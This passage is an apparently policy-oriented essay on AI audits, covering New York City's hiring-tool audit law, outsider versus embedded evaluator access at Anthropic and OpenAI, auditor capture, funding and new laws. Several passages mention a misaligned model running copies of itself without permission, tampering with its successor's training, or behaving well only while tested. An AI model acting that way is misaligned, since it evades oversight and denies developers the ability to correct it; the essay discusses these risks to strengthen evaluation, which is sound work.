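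One employer said that, to comply, it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. If the tools were biased, this change protected only candidates for jobs in the city.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, and the researchers could not establish why.

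An employer might well keep a bad result to itself. The maximum penalty for doing so is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would give the plaintiffs evidence. An employer that repaired its tool and published the old figures might be worse off than one that published nothing.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and had located 44 reports containing 116 audits by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The results in this larger collection were less favorable, since 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below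 0.8.

Even these ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

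Suppose the hiring tool shortlisted 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, and also considered 25 applicants who did not give their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, it shortlisted 42 of 125 women, for an impact ratio of 0.56. If it shortlisted all 25, the ratio is 0.89. On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resemble the others in sex and race, the share falls to 28%.

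This also makes it hard to see whether anyone repaired a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the first report, and few gave a version number. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader often couldn't tell whether the vendor had improved the tool, the employer had changed how it used it, or more applicants had filled in the form.

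Some audits could not have revealed a fault. In at least one, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published case in which that firm had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper. In December 2025, after reviewing the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

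The department waited for complaints instead of looking for violations, and many complaints would never have reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Candidates also have little reason to complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them.

The department responsible for checking the audits reviewed those that 32 companies had commissioned and published, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

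This review was itself an audit, and its findings have reached at least the second of the five steps. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. DLA Piper told its clients to expect stricter enforcement, but the law firm sells compliance advice and so has an interest in saying this.

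The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, WilmerHale, attributes this to more money and staff and to a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought his approach from the Federal Trade Commission. If employers soon start to fix their hiring tools, it will be hard to tell whether the comptroller's review, the new commissioner or the larger budget was the reason.

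Those who agree to recommendations may also fail to carry them out. The comptroller examined the city government's own use of AI in 2023 and later checked whether it had followed the resulting recommendations. McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the city had only partially implemented them by August 2026. Without the follow-up, people could easily have assumed that the city had done everything recommended.

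### Publicity, legal duty and follow-up

Publicity seems to help most when the auditor controls it. The Gender Shades auditors chose when to publish and named three competitors together, so each company had to consider how it would look if only the others improved. Under Local Law 144, the employer publishes its own result and decides whether the law applies, so publicity gives it a reason to avoid producing or posting an audit. Publicity is not sufficient even when the auditor controls it, since most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center study were public and still had no documented response.

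Local Law 144 produced few visible audits, and nobody can show that it led to repairs. But it never required repairs, so it is weak evidence about whether legal duties can produce them. A fairer test would be a law that set a limit, gave the company a deadline and let an agency stop the use of a tool that still failed to meet it. There was only one binding action among 211 adverse findings, which suggests that governments have rarely tried this with frontier AI.

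Follow-up has the clearest benefit, because it lets people check whether a repair happened. Raji and Buolamwini's retest corrected IBM's figure, and the comptroller's second visit showed that the city had not finished. Follow-up may also make repairs more likely, since a company that expects another test has more reason to do the work, but the company could also learn to pass that test and leave similar faults unrepaired.

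None of this shows that audits cause repairs. Gender Shades involved publicity, rivalry, advance notice and a fairly easy repair, and a single case can't show which of these mattered. Researchers are also more likely to write about an audit that changed something than one that a company ignored. For Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

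Better evidence would not be very difficult to collect. Evaluators could report 60 flaws of similar seriousness to the companies and set a date for a public retest of 30 of them, chosen at random. Six months later they would test all 60. If companies had repaired 20 of the flaws with a retest date and 10 of the others, the date probably made a difference. This method would suit lesser faults such as stereotyped stories, but it would be wrong to use it for flaws that help people build weapons, because every company should face a deadline for those.

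## Can auditors get enough access and stay independent?

A retest of this kind needs an auditor who can examine the company's systems closely and will publish a bad result, and such auditors are hard to find. An outsider who sends prompts to a chatbot has no obligations to the company, but she sees little of the system. An evaluator who works inside the company can read training records and question engineers, but the company decides how long she stays, and she may become friends with the engineers after a few months.

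### What outsiders miss

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 500 requests for help with making a poison, and it refuses them all. The model may lack useful information about poisons, or it may contain a great deal that a separate filter keeps out of its replies. The auditor can't tell from the refusals which is true. The difference matters if the filter fails or somebody steals the model's weights.

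Stephen Casper and colleagues describe such problems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, contributed to the paper. An auditor who can only send queries cannot study the parts of a system separately and can rarely tell the developer what caused a fault. With access to the model's weights, she could calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards, instead of guessing. She could also retrain the model slightly to check whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it.

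Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results, so they can test for likely weaknesses. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret the results.

Anthropic's hidden-objective game supports the argument for records more clearly than the argument for weights, since the training data seems to have mattered more.

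It also matters when auditors get access. Evaluators have often tested the final checkpoint, the version a developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a new model for its own work long before the public sees it. During that time, a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

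Many risks also depend on company procedures that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether monitoring software covers every internal use of the model and what staff do when the software raises an alarm. In addition, a model that recognizes tests may behave well only while it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) gives this as a reason to let evaluators look at the model's internals.

Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument. The argument is still sound for dangers that arise inside the company, but it is weaker for stereotyped stories, copied passages or emotional dependence, which reach people through the finished product. An outsider with ordinary accounts and enough time can investigate much of that without the company's permission, as the Gender Shades auditors did.

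Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so a company and an evaluator can read it very differently.

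Companies have reasons to keep some details from competitors and criminals. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. If an evaluator runs a private set of test questions on the developer's computers, the developer may learn the questions, and a later model could score well because it was trained on them.

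Apollo Research recommends that an independent reviewer examine the secret material and publish only a conclusion. The public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Whether that is an improvement depends on how independent the reviewer is.

### How evaluators moved into the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such an arrangement on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify that companies kept their promises. Under his proposal, each frontier company would give a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who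 work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, one of the creators of Gender Shades. They set five conditions:

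- companies should use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings;
- several organizations with different expertise should take part, and should be free to say where they disagree;
- evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board;
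- companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions;
- evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Some signatories run evaluation organizations and could gain work from the plan. But several of the conditions would restrict their business, especially the ban on other significant dealings with the company.

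In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, give more detail on the terms.

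| | Evaluator Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior risk staff, including private talks with employees | "Employee-like," with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
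| Scope | Several organizations across the main areas of risk | Risk assessments, including one of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control; six people for four months | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior; six weeks |
| Publication | Evaluators control the text | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say | A public report, without results on internal-only models |
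| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property | Non-public information; METR may say whether its findings depended on it | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say whether this affected its conclusions |

The two companies offered noticeably different things. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts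 Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for. But the assessor may never learn of an engineer who has noticed a problem, and the option does little for her if she wants to mention it without her employer knowing.

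Apollo Research also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring program was switched off for two weeks. Apollo Research can report this if the logs show the gap, but it needs OpenAI's confirmation if no logs exist. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

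The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a remark over lunch may be wrong. But an employee's word may be the only evidence that a log is missing.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap. Apollo Research argued for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in models the public can't use. Transluce will examine at least one such model. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but everyone else will read only about models OpenAI has released.

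METR's assignment at OpenAI sounds more independent. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehavior in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company should not count as an independent auditor of a client that has tried to buy it.

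### The first results from inside Anthropic

METR's terms have improved within a year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could withdraw partway through for any reason. They could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

Anthropic still had a right of veto over METR's review of part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. But their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report about itself. Anthropic gave up the veto under the October terms. Boero (2026) emphasized this change in *Six évaluateurs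 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French account of the announcement.

The most informative test of embedding so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

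METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

An outsider could have estimated some of this from public benchmark scores, but METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures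 that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt. METR suggested the wording "roughly two," which would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission, so this case is a good example of what access can add.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redactions matter more here than they would for a simple measurement, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read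 it differently can't see it.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, objected to redaction as soon as Amodei proposed it. He told Krywko that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it starts by reserving the right to hold things back. Amodei answered that Anthropic would redact only material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, and never a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

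The METR assessment gives some support to both sides. Anthropic let an awkward conclusion stand, as Amodei had promised. But "proprietary" covered most of the best evidence, and the reason Anthropic gave concerned its competitors. That reason can be about safety as well as business, since Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. A neutral referee who has read the full text could settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which offers some protection, though the committee is part of the organization the report is about.

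### Capture

Capture happens when an overseer comes to share the outlook or interests of those it is supposed to oversee. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. Edwards called the embedding plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

But Chiodo also insists that auditors need people more than documents. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them gets no more done than one with no documents at all. Together, his two points describe the dilemma, because the conversations that make an audit informative may also make it more lenient.

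Amodei's comparison with banks offers limited reassurance, because bank supervisors have struggled to stay independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks, and one interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors worked for a public institution with legal powers, whereas METR has no such powers and works at Anthropic by invitation.

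There are several ways to reduce the danger. Auditing organizations can rotate their staff so that nobody stays at a company long enough to become a colleague, and they can keep part of the team outside to review the insiders' conclusions. Companies can also employ several evaluators, as the Evaluator Forum recommends, because a lenient report is more embarrassing when another evaluator has written a tougher one. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These periods generally stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the companies they have examined, and so from writing reports with a future employer in mind.

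Each of these safeguards has a drawback. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks is unlikely to have been captured, but may only just have learned which questions to ask. Rotation loses knowledge that takes months to acquire, and several competing teams take up more of the engineers' time.

Access can also influence an evaluator much as money can. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for its pilot, but the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its pilot. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access to the leading companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if it isn't paid. Nothing suggests that either organization has softened a finding, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refuses. That promise is a useful safeguard because it discourages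 OpenAI from refusing.

OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But a company with this right could also turn away the most troublesome person on the team. Transluce could make this harder by publishing how many people OpenAI rejects.

Another objection is that companies should not arrange their own oversight at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Better terms for METR would not answer his objection, because Anthropic would still be offering them.

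### Audit-washing and the value of the evidence

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a product or company look responsible. It can happen even when the auditor is honest. For example, Transluce could write a careful report on a few of OpenAI's tests, and a salesperson could then tell a hospital that independent assessors have examined the company from the inside. The report and the salesperson's claim could both be true, even though the report contains nothing about medical advice.

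Full disclosure of the terms makes this harder. Because Transluce announced in advance what it would not be able to see, journalists could compare the pilot with Altman's promise and report the difference. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, an Evaluator Forum standard for this purpose. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help readers who don't read the terms.

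Even an auditor with complete access may learn little if the tests are poor. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access arrangements produce useful results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

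Embedded audits are hard to repeat because they can depend on a company's private records, which hardly anyone else can see. When an outside researcher queries a public chatbot, others can send the same queries and compare the results. A second embedded team could repeat the first team's work, which is another reason to have more than one.

Expertise is also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, was far smaller than that and could investigate one question in depth but not the whole company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that internal teams know their systems best and that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. That is true, but we would expect the companies to say so, and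 it doesn't mean internal teams should make the final judgment.

### Who pays for evaluations

Embedded teams are the exception. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies which organization ran each evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and who paid for it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining evaluations, roughly 166, average just over two per system card.

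The same outside organizations appear in several developers' reports, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

The count gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a three-month investigation, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. The same names may also recur because few organizations have the skill to do this work, and an internal evaluation can still be excellent.

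But a ban on company money would not solve the problem of concentrated funding. If three or four foundations pay for most independent evaluation, their interests will help determine which harms evaluators look for. A foundation worried about AI-designed viruses is unlikely to pay for an inspection of a labeling contractor's payroll. Even if the auditors it funds are independent of the developer, nobody would be examining the data workers' pay. The study recommends more transparency, a wider range of funders and stronger institutions to connect funders with evaluators.

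The organization being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which can make the auditor less independent. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

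The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The lesson also applies imperfectly to AI, because no instrument can measure whether a chatbot has flattered someone too much, whereas an inspector can catch a false chimney reading by measuring again. An AI auditor who wants to please a client can choose an easier test without inventing any results. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove much of the reason to do this.

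### Designing the institutions

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They found wide differences in who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, who reads the report and what has to happen afterward. A law that requires only "an audit" leaves all of this open, and the audited company will often decide it.

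They recommend a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors can look where harm has already appeared, and an oversight board that accredits auditors and sets expectations for their work. They also want legal protection for outsiders who investigate without the company's consent. This protection deserves more attention than it has received in the debate over embedded evaluators. An outside researcher doesn't depend on the company for access, so she can publish a finding that an embedded team might hesitate to publish for fear of losing theirs. She will miss what happens inside the company, but the two kinds of auditor would have different blind spots.

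In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argue that writing more auditing standards is actively harmful, because the resulting standards are inconsistent and companies ignore them. For example, a chatbot maker that can choose among five standards could have itself audited against the one it already meets. Customers who hear that the chatbot passed an audit may then trust it more than if it had never been audited. A fixed standard also goes out of date quickly, so a company may keep passing a test that doesn't cover newer dangers.

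One proposal is for a permanent board that would develop auditing methods and revise them as AI changes. It draws on aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and accounting, where standing institutions decide what counts as an adequate inspection. The board would want auditors to cover the whole development process as well as the finished product, and it would consult people affected by AI systems.

This answers the complaint that companies choose their own tests, and it would give OpenAI the standards it told NPR were missing. AEF-1 is a modest step in the same direction, although evaluators wrote it themselves and no company has to accept it. But a board could also be captured. If most people who understand frontier models work for the companies or hope to, they will be the obvious candidates for its seats. And with only one board, a bad decision about how to measure deception or bias would affect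 every audit in the country.

### What the law provides

Companies could end the arrangements of October and November at any time, subject to their contracts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation based on five principles, which include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress required embedded evaluators, a company could no longer respond to a bad report by ending their access. This would also somewhat weaken Karpf's objection, though he might reply that a company's chief executive outlined the legislation.

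State laws already address part of this problem. In Illinois, large developers can't opt out of audits, but they still hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. They concern auditors more than models. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan to make AI auditors enroll with a state agency and to let people report their misconduct. Such a register addresses the worry about incompetent or compliant auditors, because a firm that passes everybody would risk its place on the register. SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies, designated by the state, to certify AI models. In its early form, it would also have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This plan resembles the standards boards that Manheim and colleagues want, but the legal protection is what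 critics fear when they say that audits could shield companies.

Both laws are about compliance audits, which require the auditor to look at documents and procedures. She will see things that a tester who can only prompt the model can't, but she has no duty to look for harms that state law doesn't mention. The governor's group of experts was due to give advice in November that might widen or narrow the role of audits in the state.

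The European Union has gone furthest on access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, appoint independent experts to examine it, and fine a provider that refuses.

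These powers answer several objections. The company does not choose the examiner, set the scope or pay the fee, and it can't veto the report. The Commission can also decide for itself what access is appropriate and insist on it, which in principle settles what Charnock and colleagues found unclear in the code of practice. An official who visits for one investigation has less time to form friendships with staff than an evaluator who works in the company's office all year.

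The same official also has less time to learn how the company works, and has to know what to ask for. METR found the gap between Anthropic's public and private reports after weeks inside the company. A Commission inspector could demand both reports, but only if she knew that both existed. The Commission will also have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. It could gain some of that inside knowledge without a company's invitation by hiring the embedded evaluators' former staff or protecting employees who come forward.
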